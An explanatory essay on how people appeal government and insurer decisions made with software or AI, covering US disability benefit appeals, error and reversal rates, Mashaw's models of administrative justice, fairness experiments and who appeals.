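# Appeals and Error Correction for Decisions Made with AI Systems

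## What is an appeal, and how does AI change the decision being appealed?

An appeal is a request to review a decision and change it, made by the person it affects or someone acting for them. Benefit agencies, health insurers and online platforms receive many appeals because they decide large numbers of cases under common rules, a process lawyers call mass adjudication. Some of these decisions are wrong, and an appeal is often the only practical remedy for someone refused a benefit or treatment.

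Software has long had a part in these decisions. The US Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, has used AI for more than 20 years, according to its *Super intelligence at Social Security* ("super intelligence" is the agency's current name for AI). An "AI-mediated decision" is any decision about a person that software makes alone, recommends, triggers with a flag, or drafts for an official. Its contestability is how far that person can in practice challenge it and get an error corrected.

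### One claim, from the field office to federal court

The Social Security Administration runs two disability programmes: Disability Insurance, for people with a work record, and Supplemental Security Income (SSI), for people with little money. Both have the same sequence of appeals. A warehouse worker with a disabling back problem, for example, might apply for benefits.

She files at a local field office, by phone or online, and lists her conditions and her doctors. The field office does not evaluate her back condition; a state agency, Disability Determination Services, usually does, according to the Social Security Administration's *Disability Determination Process*. An examiner there works from the forms and medical records and may phone or write to her but does not normally meet her, as the Congressional Research Service's *Examining Changes to Social Security's Disability Appeals Process*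 explains. Examiners work quickly. They now clear 13 percent more cases a week, according to the Social Security Administration's *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (2026).

The examiner turns her down. The rules for this initial decision and most of what follows are in *Determinations, Administrative Review Process, and Reopening of Determinations and Decisions*, part of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The agency must decide on the "preponderance of the evidence", or what is more likely than not. It must also send her a letter that gives its reasons in simple language and sets out the evidence behind them. She then has 60 days from receiving the letter to ask for a review. If she misses the deadline without a good excuse, the decision binds her and she loses the later steps, including the right to go to court.

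Her first appeal is a reconsideration, the American name for an internal review. Someone who took no part in the first decision reviews the whole claim, including any new evidence she sends, according to the Social Security Administration's *Disagree with Your Disability Decision?* (2021). For a new applicant, this is a review on paper. A person who already receives benefits and loses them on medical grounds can have a hearing at this stage, but must ask within 10 days to keep receiving payments in the meantime, according to the Social Security Administration's *Understanding Supplemental Security Income Appeals Process* (2025).

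Ten states went without reconsideration for about two decades, but the Social Security Administration had restored it everywhere by mid-2020, according to its *2026 Annual Report of the SSI Program* (2026). The Empire Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, reports that advocates asked Congress in 2023 to abolish the step. They argued that far fewer people are approved at reconsideration than at hearings, and that the step adds delay and leads some claimants to give up.

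If reconsideration fails, the worker can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the same federal agency but took no part in either earlier decision. This is probably the first time she speaks to the person who will decide her case. She can appear in person, by video or by phone, bring a representative and question witnesses, who may include a medical or vocational expert called by the judge. The process is meant to be informal and non-adversarial, so no lawyer argues against her. She can submit new evidence, but she must send it to the judge, or at least tell the judge about it, at least five business days before the hearing. After that, the judge may refuse it unless she has a good reason for the delay, such as serious illness or misleading information from the agency. The judge then weighs the evidence afresh.

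The Appeals Council, also within the agency, is the next level above the judge. It mostly asks whether the judge made a mistake: an error of law, an abuse of discretion, or a finding not supported by "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. The Social Security Administration's *Cases the Appeals Council will review* sets a strict test for new evidence. The material must be new and relevant, concern the period up to the hearing decision, and have a reasonable probability of changing the outcome, and she must have a good reason for submitting it late. A scan showing that her back got worse after that decision belongs in a new application. The Council can refuse to review the case, decide it, or send it back to a judge.

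The last step is external review by a federal district court. The court works from the agency's record and normally takes no new evidence. It can send the case back to the agency for more evidence if that evidence is material and she had good cause for leaving it out earlier. A claimant's brief in a case on FindLaw quotes this test. The court can also dismiss her case or order the agency to pay.

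Going through every level of appeal can take several years. The case file is easiest to change in the early stages and gets harder to change at higher levels, so an early mistake in the file, whether made by a person or a program, is easiest to remove early.

### Two kinds of error and three kinds of rate

An agency can get a claim wrong by refusing someone who qualifies (a wrongful denial) or approving someone who does not (a wrongful grant).

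Appeals bring up almost only wrongful denials, because someone has to ask for an appeal. Under the rules in the eCFR, a judge holds a hearing only if a party requests it in writing, and only people who are dissatisfied with the decision or could lose something by it are entitled to ask. Someone who wrongly received a benefit has no reason to appeal, and a non-adversarial system has no opponent to do so instead. There are exceptions. The Appeals Council can review a judge's decision on its own initiative, and the Social Security Administration warns claimants that an appeal reopens the entire decision, including the parts in their favour. In unemployment insurance, a former employer can contest a grant. But an agency that wants to know about its wrongful grants needs quality review, in which it checks a sample of decisions that it picks itself, whether or not anyone complained.

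Three rates are also easy to confuse. The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that people appeal. The reversal rate is the share of decided appeals in which the decision changes, wholly or partly, in the appellant's favour. The error rate is the share of all decisions, appealed or not, that are wrong under the rules that govern them.

Suppose an agency decides 1,000 claims, and an all-knowing auditor sorts them like this (the numbers are invented):

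| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | 560 | 40 | 600 |
| Denied | 320 | 80 | 400 |

The agency made 120 errors in 1,000 decisions, an error rate of 12 percent. Of the 400 people denied, 100 appealed, an appeal rate of 25 percent, and 50 of those won, a reversal rate of 50 percent. The reversal rate is much higher than the share of all denials that were wrong, which is 80 in 400, or 20 percent. Even if all 50 people who won had been wrongly denied, 30 wrongful denials and all 40 wrongful grants remain uncorrected.

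The reversal rate can change with the number of people who appeal, even if the agency's original decisions stay the same. If 20 people had appealed and 16 had won, the rate would have been 80 percent. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean that the first examiner made a mistake. The warehouse worker might win at her hearing because of a scan that the first examiner never had.

### Four ways software enters a decision

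Software can make decisions on its own. Medicaid is the US public health insurance for people on low incomes and many disabled people, and in many states a computer system determines who gets it. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026) reported in *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* that such systems have a history of errors. Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan, was eligible, but an error in the state's system led to a denial in 2025. Noon disputed the denial for months before the state reversed it, and wanted to give up several times. A system of this kind may contain no machine learning, but that makes little difference to the person refused.

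Software can also make a recommendation and leave the decision to a person. The recommendation may be a score, a proposed outcome, or something less direct, such as a selection of facts from the file that favour one outcome. The US Department of Veterans Affairs is an example of the less direct kind. Its officials say that AI will not replace the people who process veterans' claims, but a member of Congress said that some employees report getting incorrect information from the department's claims technology, according to Robles (2026), in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*. Social Security plans to improve a tool for analysing medical language as part of its work on disability claims, according to *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*, from the TMF, a federal fund for modernising government technology.

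A flag routes a case without deciding the claim. It may send the case to a fraud investigator, to the back of the queue, or to the front. Social Security uses a predictive model to screen new disability applications and puts those likely to succeed on a fast track, the "quick disability determination" process. A claimant left off the fast track can seek review of the eventual decision on the claim, but not of the fast-track choice, which the eCFR lists among the actions that carry no right to administrative or judicial review. Flags can also help catch errors. An inventory from the Social Security Administration (2024) includes Insight, a program that reads the text of disability decisions at the hearing and appeal levels and alerts adjudicators to possible quality problems before a case moves on.

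Finally, software can draft the decision and its reasons for an official to sign. Nevada's employment department bought a Google tool to do this for unemployment appeals, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* (early 2026). A referee, who is a state employee, still holds the hearing. The tool then reviews the evidence and the relevant law and writes a ruling, which the referee must approve. The state says the tool exists to "empower, not replace" referees in *NV Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry published by NASCIO, an association of state technology chiefs. The Nevada Independent's opinion column *Wrong answers, faster* treats the tool as already in use and objects that claimants cannot opt out.

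The Nevada case is unusual because the software is used in the appeal, which is how people try to get a bad first decision overturned.

### What is different about appealing such a decision

A systemic error is a single fault in a rule, a dataset or a model that makes many decisions wrong in the same way. When a human examiner misreads a rule, only their own cases are affected, but when the same mistake is built into software, it affects every matching case in every office that uses the software until someone changes the code or the data. In a year of 100,000 claims, a fault that affects one claim in 50 produces 2,000 wrong decisions, and each person receives only their own letter, which doesn't show that anyone else was affected. The best-known example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful welfare debts through an automated calculation.

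The reasons for a decision can also be hard to state. A claimant needs to know why she lost before she can decide what to send next. If an examiner refuses the warehouse worker because her records show she can still do desk work, she can go back to her doctor about that. But a statistical model may have combined hundreds of details into one score, in a way no short sentence can describe. Even when the software is simple, a letter can give the legal ground ("income above the limit") and omit the actual cause, such as someone else's wages matched to the claimant's file. If a language model drafts the letter, it can easily produce fluent reasons that may have little to do with how the decision was made.

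The first step may also have involved no human judgment. Reconsideration, as the name implies, is meant to be a second look at a claim. If software alone denied the claim, the first appeal is the first time a person considers it, and a reviewer who does only a quick double check has no earlier human judgment to check. The higher steps are even more vulnerable to this problem. The Appeals Council asks whether adequate evidence supports the judge's findings, and that limited review makes sense only if someone at a lower step weighed the evidence. Partly for such reasons, the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology and Disability Benefits' *Phase One Report* (2025) urged Social Security to give priority to human decision-making and never to use AI to limit claimants' rights.

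A referee's signature on an AI-drafted ruling does not show how carefully the referee reviewed it. Nevada officials told The Nevada Independent that the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes, with 10 to 30 more for human review. Without AI, a ruling takes from 10 minutes to several hours. On those figures, all the time saved comes from the hard appeals, where referees used to spend hours and where judgment presumably matters most. The contract required the tool to reach decisions that state workers judged correct nine times out of ten. At exactly that rate, referees handling 1,000 appeals would have 100 wrong drafts to catch.

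### Three jobs for one channel

People ask an appeal channel to do three things, and a channel can do one of them well and the others badly.

The obvious job is correcting the case. Michigan eventually did this for Marie Noon.

An appeal can also expose a wider fault. Noon's denial came from an error in the state's system, so it would be useful to find out who else the error affected and whether they still lack coverage. But an agency can reverse one decision without checking this. Someone has to record why the decision was wrong, notice the pattern and have the authority to fix the source. Social Security's appeals process at least formally allows for wider review, since the Appeals Council may take up a case because it raises a broad policy or procedural issue that affects the public. But cases reach the Council one at a time, and only after a judge has ruled.

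The remaining job of an appeal is to give the person a hearing, a chance to tell their side to someone who listens, can be persuaded, and answers. A program that rechecked every denial overnight might correct more cases than any judge, but it would not give anyone a hearing. A hearing can also be a formality. In Nevada the claimant still speaks to a referee, but software now writes the first draft of the ruling, and during testing it sometimes failed to take in all the documents from an appeal. The department's director says its staff have fixed that. Before the fix, a person could have submitted the decisive document, explained it to an attentive referee, and received a draft ruling that did not account for it.

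## What are appeals meant to achieve?

An agency with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on correcting individual cases, finding wider faults, and listening to the people affected. Much of the writing on that choice builds on the work of Jerry Mashaw, a Yale law professor who studied Social Security's disability programme and published *Bureaucratic Justice* in 1983. Mashaw used "administrative justice" to mean the qualities of an agency's decision-making that give people, including claimants it refuses, reason to accept the results.

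### Three models of a fair decision

Mashaw drew three answers from critics' writing about the disability programme, which *A Cultural Analysis of Administrative Justice* (Halliday and Scott) summarises. The answers concern the first decision on a claim. Michael Adler, a British scholar of welfare administration, later matched each answer with a typical remedy, as *Thought Styles on Administrative Justice Systems* (Arvind, Halliday and Stirton, 2024) explains.

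| | Bureaucratic rationality | Professional treatment | Moral judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Accurate decisions at reasonable cost | Meeting the client's needs | A full and equal chance to claim what one is owed |
| Typical decider | An official with detailed rules | A doctor or other professional | A judge or tribunal |
| What counts as an error | Getting the facts or the rule wrong | Misjudging what this person needs | Deciding without properly hearing the person's case |
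| Remedy | Internal review | A second opinion, or a complaint to a professional body | An appeal to a court or tribunal |

Under bureaucratic rationality, legislators have already decided who deserves help. Officials only have to sort true claims from false ones, on a huge scale and without overspending. Discretion is a problem because two officials who use their own judgment will treat similar people differently.

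Professional treatment works more like medicine. A doctor combines the records with what she sees for herself and reaches a conclusion that is partly art. If the patient gets worse or the treatment fails, she changes her conclusion, which isn't necessarily an admission of error.

The moral judgment approach comes from the courts. Facts alone can't settle some questions, such as whether a person acted reasonably or is responsible for her situation, so someone has to make a value judgment about her. She should be able to present her evidence and answer whatever counts against her. Disability claims have no opposing party, but the agency still treats the claimant as someone asserting a right.

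Mashaw found all three attractive but thought they competed, so that an agency that pursues one tends to displace the others. Social Security's process has elements of each: examiners follow rules, doctors supply evidence, and judges hold hearings.

### Additions, criticisms and a defence

Adler added three more models to reflect changes in how governments ran public services. Under managerialism, managers run their departments freely but answer for published performance figures, so the remedy is publicity. Consumerism relies on service standards, complaints and compensation. Under the market model, an unhappy customer switches to another provider or sues. Switching is of little use to a disability claimant, who has no alternative to the Social Security Administration.

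Halliday and Scott object that Mashaw built his list from criticism of one American programme at one time, so we should not expect it to be complete. The list also doesn't show how his models relate to one another. Robert Kagan offers a way to relate them by classifying processes as hierarchical or participatory and as legally formal or informal. Mashaw's models cover three of the four combinations but leave out the participatory and informal one, which is negotiation or mediation. An examiner who phones a claimant and works out with her which record is missing is doing something close to this, and it may be the least expensive form of error correction.

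Margaret Doyle and Nick O'Brien make the more political criticism that the models reduce justice to decisions on individual files and neglect equality and shared interests. Daly, in *In Defence of Mashaw's Administrative Justice Models*, calls this too harsh. Daly argues that Mashaw was interpreting the benefit system of the 1970s and 1980s, that nothing in the models stops officials from investigating wider problems, and that discarding the framework would leave reformers without points of reference.

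Daly is more critical of Adler's additions. In *Thinking about Administrative Justice*, on the blog Administrative Law Matters, he argues that most of them concern management and redress, and that Mashaw's originals are hard to improve on for front-line decisions. But he concedes that the originals have little to offer on "putting it right" (correcting a decision) and "setting it right" (improving the system behind it), both of which matter greatly to a study of appeals. Arvind and colleagues defend Adler by arguing that a claimant may go through the first decision and the appeal as parts of a single claim, so it makes sense to judge them together. They add that the people who use a system may not accept its designers' reasons for thinking it fair.

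### One refusal, three channels

Suppose a program reads the warehouse worker's medical records, predicts she can do desk work, and recommends a denial. The examiner agrees, but the worker says she can't sit for more than 20 minutes.

On the bureaucratic view, the agency needs to know how often the program is wrong and on which claims. Her complaint is evidence about only one claim, so statistical control is a better method. The agency draws a random sample of decisions, has skilled examiners redo them without seeing the program's recommendations, and compares the results. If the program keeps missing problems with sitting, the agency can fix it and reopen the affected claims, including those of people who never appealed. But her file may not be in the sample, and if the agency tells her that only 3 percent of its denials are wrong, she still doesn't know whether hers is wrong.

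On the professional view, she needs another doctor. A physical examination could reveal something that the records omit and that a program reading only those records would miss. The doctor can describe her condition and what would help, but whether she meets the legal definition of disability is a different question. Examining everyone would also be expensive.

On the moral view, she needs a hearing, where a judge can ask what happens when she sits, watch her try, and let her challenge the prediction. But the judge can reverse the denial without learning why the program got it wrong, and the next claimant with the same problem then gets the same recommendation.

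Her refusal could justify all three channels, and a good result in one doesn't make up for the absence of another.

### When the Constitution requires a hearing

US courts faced a version of this choice long before AI. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the government must offer welfare recipients an oral hearing with a neutral decision-maker before stopping their benefits. The ruling is close to Mashaw's moral judgment model.

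Six years later, the Court took a narrower view in a disability case. A man named Eldridge had first received benefits in June 1968, and in March 1972 the state agency that monitored his condition sent him a questionnaire, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The agency later ended his benefits without a prior hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) upheld that procedure and set out three things to weigh:

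1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk of wrongly taking it away under the existing procedures, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that extra safeguards would require.

The result differed partly because welfare goes to people with almost nothing else to live on, while disability insurance doesn't depend on financial need. Eldridge could also have a hearing after the benefits stopped. *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*, an encyclopedia entry on the case, explains that anyone who won at that stage received full back payment. Back payment does not help much with rent that was due months earlier. Social Security's current rules are more generous than *Mathews* requires, since some people who appeal within 10 days can keep their payments while they wait.

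The three factors amount to a cost-benefit test, although the Court did not assign numbers to them. A new safeguard is justified if the harm it prevents outweighs the burden it imposes. Under this test, a hearing is valuable only to the extent that it prevents mistakes.

### What does an error cost?

*How Much of What Quality?* (Mashaw, 1980) did the *Mathews* calculation with real figures. An average disability claim was worth about $30,000, and the agency spent less than $500 to decide it. If a better procedure got one more decision right in every 100, it would save an average of $300 per claim (1 percent of $30,000). That would justify raising the cost of each decision by 60 percent, from $500 to $800. By this reasoning, almost any safeguard would be worth its cost.

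Mashaw didn't trust the result. Avoiding a wrongful grant clearly saves the programme $30,000, but avoiding a wrongful denial moves the same sum from taxpayers to the claimant, with no net gain in dollars. The transfer is worth making because the money does more good for the claimant than for taxpayers, but that benefit can't be measured in dollars.

Errors also differ in how bad they are, because disability is a matter of degree while the decision is yes or no. In Mashaw's examples, calling a famous athlete disabled, or a woman in a coma fit for work, is obviously a worse mistake than misjudging a 55-year-old semi-skilled man with high blood pressure and a bad back.

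His graph makes this precise. Let *s* be the severity of a person's disability. As *s* rises, the social benefit of paying her rises and the social cost, which includes lost work and taxpayers' resentment, falls. *V(s)* is the benefit minus the cost, and the legal threshold should be where it equals zero. Wrongly denying someone above the threshold loses *V(s)*, and wrongly paying someone below it loses −*V(s)*. The loss from either error is therefore |*V(s)*|, which is close to zero near the threshold and grows with distance from it.

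In a hypothetical example, severity runs from 0 to 100, the threshold is 50, and *V(s)* equals *s* − 50. Denying a person at 90 loses 40 units, and denying a person at 52 loses 2. Preventing one error of the first kind would therefore do as much good as preventing 20 of the second.

Mashaw argued that if most of the cases that reach judges are close, either result is defensible, and looking for the "correct" answer costs a lot and achieves little. The hearing would then serve mainly to settle the dispute in a way people can accept, which is a good reason to have an independent judge and a personal process. He thought quality review should concentrate on clear errors, and he expected it to achieve more before the hearing, because the cases at that earlier stage are not all close.

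He also saw problems that the graph doesn't show. People lose faith in a programme when similar claimants get different results, even if each result is defensible. A strict grid of age, education and work experience would make decisions more consistent, but a claim could then depend on whether someone was 44 or 45. Giving every judge a quota of grants would make claimants compete for something the law treats as an individual entitlement.

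Checking decisions can also delay payments. Mashaw again used hypothetical figures, this time to compare checking judges' decisions before payment starts with checking them afterwards. Suppose judges decide 100,000 cases a year and benefits last 60 months. If early checks remove errors in an extra 1 percent of cases, they prevent 60,000 months of wrongful payments. Holding up 5 percent of cases for three months delays at most 15,000 months of payments. Early checks look better on these figures, but the agency checked afterwards. Mashaw suspected that officials didn't want to add to the wait for people who had already waited so long for a hearing.

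The analysis is a persuasive guide to where an agency should look for errors, but a weaker account of what the agency owes each person. The claimant at 52 loses the same monthly cheque as the claimant at 90, and it would be odd to tell the first that her entitlement matters less because her case was close.

Software may also change which errors an agency makes. A human examiner presumably makes most mistakes on close cases, but a program that matches a claimant to someone else's wages can refuse her however strong her claim is. Some of those refusals will involve claims far above the eligibility threshold. These are the most serious errors by Mashaw's measure, and they should be the easiest for a person who opens the file to spot.

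### Could accurate software be enough?

In *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks that accurate and well-tested software could satisfy most of US administrative law as it stands. He says the law has never required complete transparency. An inspector who fines a company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate but doesn't have to explain how it works. Similarly, an agency could justify an algorithm by describing its purpose and general design and showing that its results are at least as good as those of the current process. Courts already defer to agencies on technical questions, but agencies would still have to show that they had considered the main design options and tested the system properly.

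Coglianese goes further and argues that automation could serve the law's aims better than officials do. Much of administrative law exists to control officials' considerable discretion. Coglianese cites a 2011 study of one Social Security office, where the 15 most active judges' grant rates ranged from under 10 percent to over 90 percent. Under *Mathews*, a system that makes fewer errors at lower cost does well on the second and third factors.

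The thermometer comparison has a weakness, though. Anyone can check a thermometer against a better one, but there is no comparable instrument for disability, so an agency would probably have to test its algorithm against past human decisions. If one judge grants 10 percent of claims and another grants 90 percent, it is unclear which of them the algorithm should match.

Coglianese is concerned that an automated state might be accurate and still lack empathy. The *Mathews* factors leave almost no room for listening or concern. He rejects a general right to a human decision, because it would preserve human error and bias along with human contact. He would rather have software do the routine work so that officials have time to listen to people and help them. Courts could require human contact when the stakes are high enough.

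The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that people affected by adjudication take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour, and that anything that makes this participation meaningless destroys the integrity of the process. By that standard, an official who kindly explains a decision but cannot change it offers comfort rather than an appeal. Another legal philosopher, Jeremy Waldron, argues that legal procedure treats people with respect because it assumes they have their own view of how a rule applies to them. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) discusses both philosophers.

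*The Automated Administrative State* argues that government agencies should adopt an automated tool only when it strengthens what makes them legitimate. Under that rule, an agency couldn't justify replacing a hearing with software just by showing that the software was equally accurate.

### Do people value being heard when they lose?

Fuller and Waldron make claims about what a fair process requires. Researchers can test whether people care about being heard, apart from winning, and psychologists did so well before modern AI. Robert Folger found in 1977 that having a say reduced people's sense of injustice even when it didn't improve their result. In 1990 Allan Lind and colleagues found that having a say raised fairness ratings even when it came too late to affect the decision. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reviews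 both findings.

Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of test with AI judges. In September 2020 they gave each of 1,710 Americans a short story about John Smith, who wanted a refund for a camera, bail before trial, or a lighter sentence. He lost in every version. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. In March 2021 they repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

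| Change in average fairness rating | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The reasoning is easy to follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

So a hearing made the process seem fairer even though John lost. The larger experiment detected no difference in how much a hearing raised perceived fairness when the decision-maker was an algorithm rather than a human. Together, a hearing and clear reasoning raised perceived fairness about as much as using an algorithm lowered it, so an algorithm with both would seem roughly as fair as a human judge with neither.

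The effects are modest, about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and the participants were judging a stranger's loss rather than their own. In an exploratory analysis, beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap between humans and algorithms than beliefs about voice or understanding did. Some of the preference for a human judge may therefore fade if people come to believe that algorithms are more accurate.

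Wang and colleagues asked 1,919 US job seekers to make eight choices, each between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 percent), and which protections they offered. People were 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it let rejected applicants ask for human review. An independent bias audit added only 6.8 points. Having a human make the decision added about 27 points, roughly the same as cutting wrongful rejections from 30 percent to 10 percent.

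The value of an appeal changed by less than 3 percentage points in either direction across the whole range of error rates. If people wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more when the system made more mistakes, so this is good evidence against the simplest error-correction theory. But it doesn't prove that people want a hearing for its own sake. As Wang and colleagues point out, applicants may doubt that appeals work in a system that makes many errors, or may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests. The experiment also left out the time and effort that real appeals take.

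The most worrying result is that very little human involvement can satisfy people. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration, with 7,651 participants in total. Participants read about a decision made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The researchers also varied whether the human's review was thorough or brief, according to a seminar notice of the same title in the Dutch law journal NJB. When a human had final control, the fairness gap disappeared even if the review was minimal, except among Black liberals, for whom it only narrowed.

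Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn that token human oversight can make a badly flawed algorithm look legitimate, which they call "human-washing." A claimant in Nevada might feel just as fairly treated by a referee who spent 10 minutes on an AI-drafted ruling as by one who spent three hours on the case. Agencies therefore can't rely on satisfaction surveys to learn whether their appeals correct errors.

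## Who appeals, and who does not?

An appeal system can correct only the decisions that people appeal. In the United States, most people whose disability benefit claims are denied never appeal.

### One year's claims, followed to the end

Supplemental Security Income gives the clearest view of this, because the Social Security Administration follows each year's claims through every level of appeal. Adults filed 1,206,007 disability claims in 2019. The agency allowed 294,047 of them at the initial decision and denied the other 911,960. The later steps are in the Social Security Administration's *Single-Year Tables Consistent With the 2025 SSI Annual Report* (2025):

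| Step | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant appealed the initial denial | 366,927 | 40.2% of initial denials |
| Agency allowed the claim at reconsideration | 36,688 | 10.4% of reconsiderations |
| Claimant appealed again after a second refusal | 228,894 | 72.3% of second refusals |
| Agency or court allowed the claim at a later level | 91,147 | 38.2% of later decisions |

Nearly 14,000 of the appeals went straight to a hearing, because the Social Security Administration was still restoring reconsideration in the ten states that had gone without it.

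The Social Security Administration's *Single-Year Tables Consistent With the 2026 SSI Annual Report* (2026) update the final count. By mid-2025, 422,885 of the 2019 claimants had won benefits at some level. Subtracting the initial allowances leaves 128,838 people who won on appeal, or 14.1 percent of those initially denied. Another 1,950 were still waiting.

Far more people dropped out of the process than lost at the end of it. After the initial denial, 545,033 people did not appeal, and another 87,509 stopped after reconsideration. Together they make up 69 percent of everyone denied. Fewer than 150,000 went beyond reconsideration and lost, and the Social Security Administration counts among them people whose appeals it dismissed because they filed late or missed the hearing. Some of those who dropped out may have found work, filed a new claim or accepted that they didn't qualify. The tables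 don't separate them from people with strong claims who gave up.

The appeal rate stayed between 38 and 46 percent for every filing year from 1988 to 2021. The share of decisions above reconsideration that claimants won changed much more, falling from 63 percent for claims filed in 1991 to 38 percent for claims filed in 2019. Between the 2008 and 2013 filing years, this success rate fell from 54 to 38 percent while the appeal rate rose from 41 to 46 percent. Claimants don't know their odds when they decide whether to appeal, and after the 2008 financial crisis many may have had nothing else to live on. The appeal rate therefore seems a poor guide to how strong the denied claims are.

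### Who the appellants are

*Social Security Disability*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that people who appealed disability decisions were older and had less education than working-age adults in general. But the same is probably true of most people who apply for disability benefits, so this doesn't show which applicants appeal after a denial. To find that out, researchers need to compare appellants with people who received the same kind of decision and did not appeal.

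Property tax makes that comparison possible because every home gets a valuation and every owner can challenge it. Between 2021 and 2023, Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, introduced a new machine-learning model to value homes, one area at a time. An owner who thinks the valuation is too high can appeal to the county assessor and then to a Board of Review, whose figure determines the tax bill. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, examined 3.7 million valuations from 2021 to 2024, one per residential property per year.

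| | Average | Home with 2.7 times the assessed value | Neighbourhood entirely Black and Hispanic, compared with one that has no Black or Hispanic residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner appeals to the assessor | 13.4% | +6.5 points | −5.4 points |
| Appellant ends up with a lower value | 50.4% | +22.9 points | +7.7 points |
| Average reduction for appellants | 4.6% | +3.0 points | +2.1 points |
| Appellant hires an agent | 61.9% | No clear difference | −12.4 points |

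These comparisons are between properties of the same type, in the same township and year. (The odd multiple of 2.7 comes from Liu's use of logarithms.)

Owners of expensive homes appeal more often, win more often and get larger cuts. They are not detectably more likely to hire an agent, so professional help is probably not the main reason they succeed, although they may hire better agents.

Homeowners in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents appeal less, but those who do appeal win more often. Liu suggests that they may appeal mainly when the error is obvious. If so, some of the owners who didn't appeal would probably have won too, though Liu couldn't observe how much the county had overvalued their homes.

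Because owners of expensive homes do so well on appeal, Liu also checked whether appeals had undone the fairness gains from the new model. Under the old system, Chicago had overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones. Liu measured this by the slope of the logarithm of the assessment-to-price ratio against the logarithm of the sale price. A slope of zero means cheap and expensive homes are assessed at the same share of their price. In 2020 the slope was −0.43, so a house that sold for $543,000 was assessed about 35 percent lower, relative to its price, than a $200,000 house in the same township.

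The new model moved the slope about halfway to zero. The slope improved by 0.216 in the values the county first mailed to owners, by 0.219 after appeals to the assessor, and by 0.216 after appeals to the Board. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the estimate compares Chicago with only two suburban areas, but appeals clearly made almost no difference to it. They probably changed valuations too little to affect the slope much. Across all the sales Liu studied, the two stages of appeal altered about 15 percent of valuations and lowered the average by 1.2 percent.

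Appeals had not reduced the old bias either. In 2020 the slope was −0.430 before appeals and −0.433 after both stages. This systemic error cost owners of cheap homes money every year. The county reduced it by replacing the model.

### Why people let a decision stand

In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1981), William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat divided the path to a legal claim into "naming, blaming, claiming". A person has to notice that something has harmed her, hold someone responsible, and ask for a remedy. Most potential disputes end before the person makes a legal claim, so only a small part of what goes wrong reaches courts and tribunals.

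Software can keep a dispute from starting. For example, a claimant whom Social Security's predictive model leaves off the fast track probably never learns of it, so she doesn't know she may have been harmed.

In health insurance, many people who notice a denial still do not appeal it. The Commonwealth Fund, a health policy foundation, surveyed 4,589 privately insured American adults between July and October 2025. *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, published in June 2026, reports that 21 percent said an insurer had refused in the past year to cover care that a doctor had recommended for them or a family member. Of this group, nearly nine in ten blamed the insurer for the denial, but only about half appealed.

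Among people who did not appeal a refusal to pay for care they had already received, 56 percent were unsure they had the right to appeal and 34 percent were unsure whom to contact, according to Fierce Healthcare's *21% of adults experienced a coverage denial in the past year*. Gupta (2024), in *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers*, reported similar uncertainty in an earlier survey, from 2023, where more than half of those who did not challenge an unexpected medical bill were unsure of their rights. People know even less about external review. In another 2023 survey, by the health policy organisation KFF, only 40 percent of consumers thought they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

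Others knew enough to try appealing but found it too much work. One man in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups, whose insurer refused to pay for genetic testing during his wife's cancer treatment, said he asked eight people the same question and got eight different answers. A woman contesting an ultrasound bill said staff passed her around and she waited days for someone to return her calls.

Some people also fear that appealing will leave them worse off. Some patients said their doctor or hospital had threatened to send the unpaid bill to a debt collector while they waited for the insurer's decision. Oscar, a man in his thirties, simply paid for his lab tests because he was busy and worried about his credit record. Disability claimants who appeal risk losing the parts of a decision that went in their favour.

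Some people expect to lose whatever they do. John, whose insurer stopped covering his physical therapy after shoulder surgery, suspected that insurers refuse coverage at first to see who will fight. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, similarly argues in *Rationing by inconvenience* (2025) that insurers count on patients not appealing. A low appeal rate can't prove that motive, but it saves insurers money whenever the original denial was wrong.

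Distrust may also explain some of the racial difference in Cook County. In a survey experiment with Indiana homeowners, Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon (2024, *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals*) found that lack of information and perceived discrimination both contribute to lower appeal rates among minority owners.

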